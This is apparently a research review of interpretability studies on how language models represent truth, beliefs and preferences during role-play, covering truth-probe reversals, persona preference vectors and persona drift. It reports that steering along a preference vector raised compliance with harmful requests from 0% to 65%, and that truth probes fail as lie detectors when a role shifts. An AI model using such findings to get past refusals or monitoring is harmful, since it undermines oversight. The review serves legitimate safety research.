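Playing Darwin barely changed what a model represented as true, but some conversations reverse a very similar measurement. Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). After a conversation in which the model's lines claimed mystical powers, its activations represented false answers on that subject as the factual ones. The researchers interpret the reversal as a sign that representations follow the role the model is playing.

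### Scoring both answers to a question

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions, then filtered them by hand so that the factual answer was "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space or whether the model is a large language model. Others concerned a particular conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective experiences). For each question, they placed each answer in the model's turn and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". This let them see how the model represents even answers it would not give itself.

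They trained a linear probe on the generic questions to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. For a question q and an answer a, the probe gives a score φ(q, a), which is higher for answers that look factual. The margin score compares the two answers to every question in a set:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the other one. For example, if "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound in space, that question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1, the question adds −2, and the activations now represent the false answer as more factual. Raising or lowering both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged.

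### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first trained the probe only on questions with no conversation before them. They then tested it after a short prompt in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers. Two sample answers follow, in which the model says that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The gap between factual and non-factual answers shrank after the instruction and reversed after the sample answers. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, and both results also appeared in another model, Qwen3 14B.

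Gemma presumably still represented the Sun's real size, since it needs the real answer to give the opposite one. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the probe had learned which answer the model is expected to give. In ordinary conversation this is also the factual answer, so the two were the same in the training data.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports the same weakness when a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A probe trained only on statements made under that prompt had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it usually ranked the false ones above the true ones.

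To remove this weakness, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set and kept the real-world labels. The new probe could no longer succeed by tracking the expected answer, because on opposite day the expected answer is the false one. All of their main results use this probe. However, a direction could classify all these questions correctly and still track which answer fits the character that a long conversation has built up.

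### What flips and what holds

The main test used two conversations. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and eventually describes itself as a god. The chakras conversation was useful partly because the correct answers to questions about chakras are less open to dispute than those about consciousness. Gemma had not generated either conversation, but the researchers inserted the transcripts as though it had, then asked their questions.

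The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, while the margin for the questions about each conversation's own subject fell below zero. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through Gemma's layers, where factuality first became readable, and persisted in the later ones. Gemma's own answers changed as well:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
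|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The opposite-day instruction covered every subject, so it affected Gemma's answers on all of them. The conversations had a narrower effect. After claiming to be a god, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong but still answered 95% of the general questions correctly, so it had not entered a general mode of saying false things. Its accuracy about its own identity also fell sharply, presumably because the character had claimed to be something other than a language model.

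The activations changed in the same direction as the answers, which is a problem for using a probe as a lie detector. This probe would have classed the god's claims about chakras as factual. The change is also evidence against the simplest version of the lasting-stance account, in which the model's own view stays readable along a fixed direction while a character contradicts it.

The correct answers might still be readable along a more general truth direction, since the probe on Gemma was trained on examples from opposite day but none from the ends of these conversations. But such a direction may have little influence on what the model says. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, steering along the most general truth direction slightly worsened the model's answers.

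The reversal seems to depend on model size. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. The smallest model may simply be worse at using the earlier parts of a conversation, so changing less does not necessarily make it more reliable.

### Changing the speaker

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, in case the reversal had depended on lines that Gemma would never have written. They changed the user's messages only where the new replies required it. The margin reversed in much the same way.

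They then used a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one insisting that they are conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin for the consciousness questions swung back and forth as the speaker changed. If the probe had been measuring Gemma's settled view of its consciousness, the margin should have stayed the same whichever copy was speaking.

This is what the current-role account predicts for the duke and the Assistant. However, the believer argues for consciousness and the sceptic argues against it, so a direction that tracked the most recent claims would swing in the same way. An experiment could separate the role from the claims by having the sceptic repeat the believer's case word for word before rejecting it.

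### A model that criticises its own performance

The closest published equivalent of an aside is an exchange that Lampinen and colleagues added to the end of the chakras conversation. The user tells the model that it has been under evaluation and asks it to review the conversation and report any problems. The model criticises its earlier lines for reinforcing misleading ideas and gives examples. After this exchange, the margin for the chakras questions had moved substantially towards the factual answers but was still below zero.

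If the margin depended only on the current role, it should have recovered completely, because a critic who calls the claims misleading should not represent them as factual. But the earlier claims were still in the transcript and may have continued to affect later activations. The critique's wording could also explain the partial recovery, since it states that some of the earlier claims were wrong. A model that weighted everything asserted so far, with extra weight on recent text, would produce the same partial shift without any change of role.

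The margin for the generic questions also fell, which the researchers had not expected, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. They suggest that criticising its own behaviour might make the model less confident about what it says next. If that is right, a truth probe's output could change during an aside for reasons unrelated to leaving the fiction.

This case also differs from the duke's aside because the user asks for the critique in a new message, whereas the duke's aside interrupts a reply without any request. The researchers measured the margin after the exchange ended, and the model did not go back to being a god. For a closer match, they would measure the margin during the critique and again after the god resumed speaking.

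### Stories have less effect

Lampinen and colleagues also tested stories that the model wrote at the user's request. After a science-fiction story about a civilisation living inside the Sun, the margins hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name had a larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the conversations had. Strange content alone therefore does not seem to cause the reversal. It seems to matter whether the model made the claims itself in its earlier turns or presented them as part of a story.

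The duke's monologue falls between these cases because the user has asked for fiction, as in the stories, but the model writes in the first person, as in the conversations. Danilov and colleagues found that ordinary Assistant replies share far more features with an assigned persona than with a story, which would fit a larger effect for role-play than for narration. But the stories may also have contained fewer direct answers to the test questions. For example, a god who says that chakras channel energy has answered a question that a narrator might never address.

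Models may keep familiar fiction separate from fact more easily than new inventions. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, researchers gave 21 models lists of 100 statements and then asked whether various true statements were correct. Some lists contained statements from well-known fiction, such as that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used made-up names, such as a city called Norminsk in Jamoates. The lists with made-up names generally led the models to retract more of the facts they had previously accepted, often more than half.

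Part of this effect may come from how the researchers counted answers. A model could call a statement true, false or neither, and they counted both "false" and "neither" as withdrawing it. Reading a hundred statements about places that do not exist could make the model more likely to answer "neither" without changing what it represents about real cities. The result is still relevant to the duke, whose valley does not appear in any famous book.

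### Why did Darwin's physics not flip?

The Darwin experiment also differs in where the researchers read the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues read theirs at the end of a plain sentence in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read theirs at the Assistant's own "Yes" or "No". This could matter because an answer is the speaker's own claim, while a sentence presented by someone else is not. But the results did not change significantly when Sturgeon and colleagues moved their sentences into the model's turn, so this difference probably does not explain much.

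The probes may nevertheless measure different properties. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and three other models. In Llama's early layers, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar sentences, but it ranked false sentences above true ones when they contained "not". By the middle layers, it handled both kinds. For arithmetic, a usable truth direction appeared only in later layers. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction. Probes trained on yes/no questions, which call for such a judgement, may therefore disagree with probes trained on plain sentences during role-play, even if both separate true from false in simple tests.

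A more important difference seems to be that the model's own turns in the chakras conversation had asserted claims on the subject being tested. The Darwin prompt describes who he is and how he speaks, but the model has not spent several turns defending the aether. Gemma's representation of general facts, which the conversation had not discussed, held up just as Darwin's physics did. On this reading, the studies are consistent with each other in that adopting a character leaves the representation of most facts unchanged, and Lampinen and colleagues show what happens to claims that the character has argued for.

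An earlier experiment by Schouten and colleagues suggests how this could happen. When they shifted a model's representation of one sentence along a truth direction, the representation of a later, logically related sentence appeared to move too. This suggests that the truth direction helps carry information from earlier statements to later ones. If Gemma represents the god's first claims as true, it may then represent later claims about chakras as true too. One could test this by having Darwin defend the aether for ten turns before applying both probes.

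Some of the questions were also about the model rather than the world. The answer to "Do you experience qualia?" depends on who "you" refers to. If the conversation has established that the speaker is a conscious machine, "Yes" is the right answer, much as "Charles Darwin" is the right answer when someone asks Darwin his name. Accuracy on identity questions fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after the chakras conversation, which fits this explanation.

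This explanation fits the chakras questions less easily, since whether the body has energy centres does not depend on the speaker. Gemma was less accurate on those questions before the conversation, at 77.8%, so the conversation may have overridden a weaker representation. Plenty of text presents chakras as real, whereas few people now dispute the science on the aether. Nobody has yet tested the same claims in both experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues say they have not established the mechanism. They also cannot rule out that asking a test question changes the role the model is playing.

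Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer that normally pushes Gemma towards "Yes" when used for steering. After the chakras conversation, the same steering pushed Gemma towards "No" on the chakras questions, but it kept its usual effect after the consciousness conversation. This shows that an intervention tested at the start of a conversation can have the opposite effect later on. The experiment does not show whether the factuality direction influences answers, because the researchers measured that direction at a different token.

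### Choosing between what Anna believes and what is real

A model that writes fiction well has to hold two versions of the same thing at once, such as a valley that is dry in one version and flooded in another. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied a minimal case, in which someone has a false belief. Their text states that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red. The model then completes one of three sentences. It should continue "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The third sentence, "The cup is", doesn't specify Anna's belief or reality, and the models usually continued it with the real colour.

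To find where the model distinguishes the versions, Steele and colleagues ran it on two texts that call for different answers, then copied the activation along a few directions from the second run into the first. If the first run's answer changes to match the second text, those directions control the answer. They found these directions with Distributed Alignment Search, which searches for the ones where copying works best and doesn't change the model itself.

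At the token for the colour, the directions that controlled the answer about Anna's belief also controlled the answer about reality. Across models from three families (Qwen, Mistral and OLMo), they had 87% to 95% of their usual effect when the question switched from one to the other. Steele and colleagues call this group of directions a value slot. It carries the value "blue" or "red" but does not determine whether the value belongs to Anna's belief or to the world. (The slots that Bogdan and Lindsey described, by contrast, hold traits of different people.)

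Steele and colleagues found what they call a router at the last token of the question, where the model selects between belief and reality. In one test, they took the router's part of the activation from a text about someone's belief regarding a different object, such as a green bowl, and copied it into the unfinished sentence "The cup is". In every test case, the model answered with the colour that Anna believed the cup to be, such as "blue". It would have answered "green" if the copied part had carried a colour. Copying from a text about reality switched the answer to a question about belief to the real colour just as reliably.

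The routers for belief and reality used nearly perpendicular directions. The researchers also removed each router from otherwise unaltered runs. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router cut accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2.2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the model probably uses the routers in normal operation.

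If something similar happens in role-play, the opening bracket could act like the words "In fact". When the Assistant began to speak, the model would look up its answer in a different version of events, without having kept that answer active during the monologue. This is a concrete mechanism for the current-role account.

However, Steele and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe at the colour token, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it distinguished perfectly between colours from the clause about belief and colours from the clause about reality. The activation therefore contained this information, even though the directions that controlled the answer did not use it. Similarly, a probe might identify every line of the monologue as the duke's view, which would show that the model represents whose view it is without showing that the model disagrees with it.

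### Paintings, films and dreams

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, the same researchers (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested whether fiction works like belief. They started from the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's theory that phrases such as "in the painting", "yesterday" and "Alice believes" all open a "mental space" in which an object can have different properties. Many other theories of meaning treat these phrases separately because they follow different logical rules.

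In three small models, the researchers found the router for one kind of space and applied it unchanged to the others. They measured the result with a transfer index:

transfer index = (cross − random) / (own − random)

Here "own" is how often the router changes the answer for the kind of space it came from, "cross" is how often it does so for other kinds, and "random" is how often randomly chosen directions do. For example, if own is 1.00, cross is 0.83 and random is 0.37, the index is (0.83 − 0.37) / (1.00 − 0.37) = 0.73. The index averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Steele and colleagues had decided in advance to count an index of 0.7 or higher as a shared mechanism, so all three models passed, though Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B did so narrowly.

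Fiction was a partial exception, as routers from sentences about paintings transferred less well than the others in all three models. Larger models also handled one space inside another, such as a painting within someone's belief, by using the same value slot but a new router for the combination. Representing a duke who lies to his prisoners within a fantasy game would require at least this much nesting.

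The models did not seem to carry the relevant value forward. When a text gave colours for two objects, a probe at a later mention of one object could read that object's colours only slightly better than the other's, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the value from the earlier text when it needs it. If opinions work the same way, a probe might fail to detect the Assistant's disagreement in the duke's fourth sentence, even though the model could express it as soon as the bracket opened.

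Another of their experiments suggests that a model's answers may not reflect everything it computes. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Changing one set of directions always changed the colour the model reported but never the person it chose under the rule. In Falcon3-3B, the same kind of change did alter the choice of person 49% of the time. Gemma's false answers about chakras might likewise not have carried over to all of its reasoning on the subject, but Lampinen and colleagues tested only yes/no answers.

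These texts are all short and artificial, and a phrase marks nearly every space. The model also describes Anna's belief from outside and never speaks as Anna. Even so, the router may explain why stories changed Gemma less than conversations did. A request for a story marks a fictional space, so a later question that mentions no space would default to reality. The chakras conversation does not mark its fiction as clearly, and the model may treat the god's claims as part of reality. If this conjecture is right, telling Gemma at the start that the god is a character in a story should prevent much of the reversal.

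### Events that could not happen

A model could also recognise some fiction by what happens in it. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied how models represent four kinds of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (chilling it with snow), impossible (chilling it with fire) and inconceivable (chilling it with yesterday, which does not describe an event at all).

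The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed in one of these respects, such as baking a cake inside a freezer and baking one inside a sigh. For each pair, they subtracted one sentence's activations at the full stop from the other's, then averaged the differences over many pairs. In models with at least two billion parameters, the resulting directions sorted new sentences at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence, and sometimes much better, so they capture more than how unusual the wording is.

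During training, models first learned to separate inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The same order appeared from early to late layers and from small to large models.

The directions also tracked people's judgements when people disagreed. Lepori and colleagues used projections from Gemma-2-9B to predict what share of people would call an event possible. Everyone thought someone could stay awake for five hours, 53% thought so for five days, and 5% for five years. The projections predicted 94%, 67% and 25%, while predictions based on the probability of the sentence were all between 59% and 63%.

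Steering suggests that these directions can affect what a model writes. Gemma-2-2B normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". When Lepori and colleagues steered it from probable towards impossible events, it produced "new song" and "video game". They call this evidence preliminary, and some of the steered text was simply garbled.

These directions would be of limited use for detecting that the duke's speech is fiction, because opening a sluice and flooding a valley are both possible, so his plan could score the same in a game as in a news report. If he commanded the water to run uphill, the model might represent that event as impossible. But Lepori and colleagues tested sentences on their own, so it is not clear whether the same direction would still mark the event as impossible after the user had established that the duke can do magic. Comparing the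 same sentence in a news report and in the fantasy game would show whether the model keeps track of what is possible in the real world while it writes about a fictional one.

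## What stays the same inside a model when the character changes?

Researchers would need a probe for the model's preferences to detect whether it disagrees with the duke. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) built this kind of probe from the choices of two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and tested whether it still worked when the model played another character.

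Several things could stay the same when the character changes. The model could represent what every character likes in the same way, so that the duke's pleasure at the flood would register just as the Assistant's pleasure at a good question does. Some of the Assistant's habits, such as caution or concern for the user, could remain active in the role without being a view of the duke. The model could also represent the Assistant's disapproval of the duke alongside the duke's own wishes, and only this disapproval would support the lasting-stance account.

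### A direction for what the model prefers

Gilg and colleagues collected 6,000 tasks, including everyday user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed the model two tasks at a time and recorded which one it chose to complete. They used these choices to estimate a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more the model tends to choose that task. For example, suppose the model almost always picks a poem over a data table, but picks the data table over a packing list only slightly more than half the time. The poem will have a much higher utility than the data table, and the data table will have a slightly higher utility than the packing list.

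They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from activations at the boundary between the user's message and the reply, and they call the probe's direction the preference vector. They trained it only on data from the default Assistant, with no persona prompt. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the estimated utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic, such as coding, out of the training data, the correlations on that topic's tasks were still 0.83 and 0.87.

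The probe also responds to small changes in what the model is supposed to like. In one test, the researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed a single sentence, so that the person found talks on AI either fascinating or dull. Out of 50 tasks, the one on the relevant subject gained the most predicted utility from the change in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

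A probe could pass that test by matching the task to a sentence in the prompt. So the researchers also wrote prompts with conflicting preferences, such as loving mathematics but finding cheese tedious, and gave the model a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't specify how likely the model should be to choose that problem. Changes in the probe's predictions still correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88, which suggests that the probe measures how the model weighs the two preferences.

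Gilg and colleagues tested whether the vector affects choices by adding it to the activations for one task's description and subtracting it from the activations for the other's. Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time at the strongest setting and about 1% of the time when they reversed the signs. A random direction of the same size had no effect. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, had described the steering effect as weak.

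The steering did not work in Qwen, even though the probe's predictions were more accurate there. However, that pilot used only ten pairs of tasks. The vector also does not seem necessary for Gemma's choices. When the researchers removed it from every token's activations, 98–99% of choices stayed the same, and removing random directions changed more of them. Other directions in Gemma probably carry enough of the same information.

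### An evil persona and a text encoder

For the hardest test, the researchers had the models play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys other people's suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, prefilled a reply that carried out each request, and applied the probe at the end of the reply. On average, Gemma's scores were 4.52 points lower for the harmful requests than for the harmless ones with no persona prompt, and 1.15 points higher with the Kross prompt.

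This would happen if Gemma used a single direction for whatever the current character likes. But the reversal might also come from the many words about cruelty and sabotage in the Kross prompt. To check this, Gilg and colleagues gave the same conversations to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder that turns text into embeddings but doesn't write replies or play characters. They trained a second probe on these embeddings to predict the same utilities. If the content of the conversation were enough to cause the reversal, this probe should show it too.

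| Average score of harmful tasks minus harmless ones | Default Assistant | Damien Kross |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The encoder's difference shrank but did not reverse. A second control used Aura, an AI character who believes she has subjective experience. Her prompt reduced the difference in Gemma without reversing it, so a persona prompt alone is not enough to cause the reversal.

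The same comparison would be useful for asides. If a menace score based on the model's activations falls at the duke's bracket, researchers could check whether an encoder-based score falls just as far. If it does, the difference in wording would be enough to explain the fall. Otherwise, the model is probably representing something about the speaker that the encoder does not capture from the text.

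The comparison is less decisive than it looks in the table. The encoder's difference shrank by about two thirds under the Kross prompt, so the text probably accounts for part of the movement in Gemma too. The encoder probe also measures more than descriptive content, because the researchers trained it on the same preferences. At the end of the user's message, it separated harmful from harmless requests better than Gemma's own probe did. The clear reversal occurred only in Gemma, at the end of a prefilled reply. The difference moved towards zero without crossing it at the end of the user's message in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen.

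A more capable encoder might also show the reversal, since anyone who reads the Kross prompt can work out that he would enjoy a bribery scheme, and such an encoder could represent that conclusion. So the comparison makes it unlikely that the reversal comes from surface features of the text, but Gemma could still be representing what Kross would like as a reader does, without adopting his preferences.

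Whichever of these is right, Gemma's reversal is evidence against a simple form of the lasting-stance account. If the Assistant's disapproval of harm persisted while the model played Kross, it did not show up as a lower score along the direction that normally measures it.

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, although the researchers did not train it to. In Gemma, their average scores were 1.9 standard deviations apart, and the order reversed when the model played a compulsive liar. This may explain why truth probes reversed during conversations in which a character argued for false claims. Part of what the probes measured may have been which answer the current character favours.

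### Seven sets of preferences

Gilg and colleagues then measured the preferences of seven personas in Gemma: the Assistant, Kross, Aura, a mathematician, a strategist who craves power, a contrarian and a slacker. They applied the Assistant-trained probe to Gemma's activations in each role and compared its predictions with that persona's choices.

Kross's utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.146, so if a probe could predict only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should correlate with Kross's utilities at about the same level. The predictions of the probe trained on the Assistant correlated with his utilities at +0.243. The researchers also trained a probe on each of the other personas and tested every probe on every other persona. In all 42 combinations, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would suggest.

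The personas share some of their representation of preferences, but perhaps not much. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's preferences. The ICML abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes the representation as "largely shared across personas", but the revised paper says only that "some preference information transfers".

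Steering transferred more fully. The Assistant-trained vector raised the chance that a persona chose the favoured task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over the six other personas. It could steer Kross into choosing helpful tasks, which he finds disgusting according to his prompt. The vector therefore does more than make the model follow its persona prompt.

On open-ended questions, steering with the same vector strengthened whichever persona was active. A judge model's rating of Kross's evilness rose from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale. In one example, the researchers gave Gemma the Kross prompt and asked what makes a meaningful life. Without steering, the response broke character, describing Gemma as a harmless AI assistant, declining to play a sadist, and recommending empathy, learning and contributing to society. With steering, the response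 stayed in character as Kross and praised betrayal and a "slow, agonising downfall".

This is one of the few experiments in which researchers kept a model in character by shifting its activations along a preference vector. The vector also weakens refusals in general. It raised the default Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, with no role involved, so the experiment does not establish that Gemma steps out of a role when it dislikes the role. Gilg and colleagues reply that Kross's evilness rose even on questions where there was nothing to refuse. But Gemma refused to play the role at all on the question about a meaningful life, which looks harmless, so some of the rise may still come from fewer refusals.

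### Is there a preference common to every persona?

If a single agent plays every persona, it might have preferences of its own. Probes trained on different personas could pick up those preferences as well as the persona's. Gilg and colleagues looked for this by training a probe on one persona and applying it to another, in the 30 combinations that did not involve the Assistant.

When a probe trained on one persona, such as the slacker, was applied while Gemma played another, such as the mathematician, its predictions leaned towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. Across the 30 combinations, predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with that persona's preferences, 0.43 with those of the persona Gemma was playing and 0.38 with the Assistant's. If the Assistant underlay both personas, the predictions should have leaned towards the Assistant's preferences.

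The researchers then removed the part of the predictions that either of the two personas could explain. What remained most resembled the mathematician's preferences, followed by the Assistant's, which were roughly level with Aura's and the strategist's. The researchers conclude that there is no clear preference common to every persona.

This result also shows how an Assistant-trained probe could mislead a researcher looking for the Assistant's view of the duke. Even if the probe's scores on the duke's lines resembled the Assistant's preferences, that wouldn't show that the Assistant was present throughout, because a slacker-trained probe would probably find traces of the slacker in the same lines. A fairer test would be to train a new probe on activations from the duke's lines to predict the Assistant's preferences. The probe would have to predict those preferences better than a text encoder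 given the same lines, since a task's subject can already be used to predict much of whether the Assistant would like it.

The experiment found no preference shared by the personas, but there could still be an agent behind them. The tasks were ordinary requests, which might not measure what such an agent cares about, such as keeping the user engaged. The agent might also represent its aims in a way that a linear probe can't detect. But the experiment is evidence against the more specific idea that every character has the Assistant's preferences underneath.

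How much personas share may also depend on how researchers create them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model beat the similarity baseline on all eleven characters that other researchers had fine-tuned into the model. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, the Assistant-trained probe's predictions correlated with the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and a sadist-trained probe's predictions correlated with the Assistant's preferences at +0.05. Personas may be more separate in the larger model, or this training may have created new preferences that use different directions.

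*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that trait directions differ between personas, and that these differences go along with differences in how well probes work and what steering does. A probe built on the Assistant may therefore be least reliable for characters who are very unlike it, such as the duke.

### Assistant features in a janitor and a dog

The Assistant-like features that Danilov and colleagues found in Gemma-3-4B are evidence that some of the Assistant's own character survives in a role. They are more direct evidence than a shared direction for preferences, which could exist without any of that character surviving. Some give a character the Assistant's habits, such as offering help or comforting the user, without changing who the character is. On average, these features were active in 82% of ordinary Assistant samples and 57% of role-play samples, but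 in at most about 2% of stories.

One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for each of the four personas, including the factory robot and the dog. Another, which makes the speaker describe itself as artificial or as a language model, was active in at least 47% of samples for every persona, although the janitor, the English teacher and the dog have no reason to think of themselves that way. Steering with random directions of similar strength never produced such effects, so they do not come simply from disturbing the model.

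The feature for validating feelings is weaker evidence than it seems. In the Assistant and role-play samples, the user expressed an emotion directly to the Assistant or the character. In the story samples, the user only asked for a story in which a character felt something. The feature might therefore be active whenever the model replies to an emotional person, whichever character it is playing. The personas' own kindness could also explain the feature, since none of the four was a villain and a kind janitor would comfort an upset customer anyway. The duke would be a better test, because his character would not explain the feature if it stayed active while he sneered at a frightened prisoner played by the user.

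The feature for being artificial is harder to explain this way and better fits a leftover default. A model playing a janitor may still represent the speaker as an AI, which would make it easier to step out of the role when necessary. But that representation would not be an opinion about the janitor. The replies were also only 50 tokens long, so the features might fade during a longer performance.

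The speakers also have less in common at deeper layers. Of the features that Danilov and colleagues selected, the Assistant and all four personas shared 24 at the early layer, 20 at the middle one and nine at the late one. In *Persona Subgraphs*, Murugan found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-2B. On average, two personas shared 21.3% of the features that either used, and the features specific to one persona were concentrated in layers 21 to 24, close to the model's output. Much of the early processing may be the same for every speaker, with the character added later.

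*Tracing the Persona Circuit*, a 2026 ICML paper, divides role-play into three stages. The model picks up cues about the requested character, combines them into a stable character signal, and then turns that signal into words. Characters often drift towards a generic assistant style when the signal is present but too weak to override the default behaviour. A small adjustment that strengthened the signal during generation made characters more consistent in long conversations and largely preserved the model's general reasoning ability.

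On this account, the Assistant constantly influences the model's words, even while the character is speaking. The duke's fifth sentence might become more polite because this influence has overridden his style, much as an actor's own accent can slip through in a long scene. That politeness would be a leftover default, and it could appear even if the model didn't represent any disapproval of the duke. It would also make the duke himself sound more like an assistant, whereas in an aside the duke stops speaking and the Assistant speaks instead.

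### Removing the persona at each decision

A leftover default should also affect what characters do. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ANIMASK* without looking at activations. They stopped 20 short stories and 20 drama scripts somewhat past the middle and had six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, play the characters from there.

Whenever a character made a choice with consequences, the researchers reran the moment without the character's personality and goals, keeping only the name, location and factual memories. A judge model classified both actions by how hard the character pushed: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line through force, threats, theft or deception. It also read the full persona, with the real action hidden, and decided which of these five categories fit the persona.

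The analysis covered 2,824 decisions by characters whose personas had remained recognisable in interviews during the story. In about three quarters of these decisions, the model chose an action that the persona supported even without the persona. The persona changed the category of action, and the character followed the persona, in only 7% of decisions for Gemini and 16–18% for the other models. A character acting as its description says it should is therefore weak evidence that the description caused the behaviour.

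The default was often more cautious than the persona called for. It was weaker at one decision in six and stronger at one in ten. When the persona called for crossing a line, the character did so 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona determines who the character is, but the model determines how far the character will go.

However, without the persona, the model still crossed the line at 66% of those decisions. The situation evidently accounted for most of this behavior, and the persona added 14 percentage points. In this default condition, the model was also still playing a named person in the story rather than speaking as the Assistant. The judge labeled "press" as the action the persona called for at 53% of all decisions, so two quite different actions could easily fall into the same category.

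A model can stay cautious even when it describes its character perfectly in interviews. Isolde Varne, a character from one of the stories, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. The model playing her scored 100 out of 100 for her traits in every interview, but it backed down when the persona called for force, just as it did without the persona. Across all the characters, interview scores barely predicted how often the persona changed the model's actions, with correlations between −0.22 and +0.09.

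The duke might likewise give a flawless speech about his contempt and then find a reason to delay opening the sluices. The Assistant may have objected all along, or the caution may have arisen only when the model had to choose an action. Behaviour alone cannot show whether anything like that caution was present during the speech.

### When the default takes over

In some cases the default replaces the character completely. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that began to refer to Paul as someone else. This happened because a software fault made the program send the instructions describing Paul only at the start of a session, although the full history of Paul's conversations stayed in the context.

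Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault deliberately. When the instructions were missing and the agent had just run one or more automated checks, it showed at least one sign of failure, such as denying that it was Paul, in 37 of 40 sessions. It showed none in 20 sessions where the program re-sent the instructions on every turn, and none in 20 sessions where the instructions were missing but the previous exchange had been a rich conversation with a person. Restoring the instructions brought Paul back in each of five sessions where he had disappeared.

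Many agents went back to normal conversation when the user corrected them, but this did not show that they were speaking as Paul. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 such agents who was talking, only one answered as Paul, and most of the others said they were Claude. In a control group that had kept the instructions, all 17 answered as Paul. He therefore distinguishes an identity that the model represents, because it is in the transcript, from one that it enacts when it says "I".

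The new identity could have come from the remaining system prompt, which belonged to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so this result doesn't establish that Claude had been present beneath Paul all along. The current-role account explains the result just as well, since the agent's identity depended on its current instructions and the kind of conversation it was in. The duke's case differs in that the request to play him is still in the context when the bracket opens.

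Paul's apparent recovery is relevant to what happens after the bracket closes. If the duke's next lines sound right, the model may have fully resumed the role, or the Assistant may now be imitating him. In Fraile Navarro's experiments, the two cases looked the same in ordinary conversation and could be told apart only by asking directly who was speaking.

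## Does a model carry a lasting emotional state beneath its words?

A person can be sad all evening while telling jokes. If a language model had a lasting emotional state like this, the state could continue while the model wrote the duke's lines, and the aside might then express it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report the most direct published search so far for such a state, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. By "functional emotions" they mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion and arise from the model's internal representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

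### Vectors for 171 emotions

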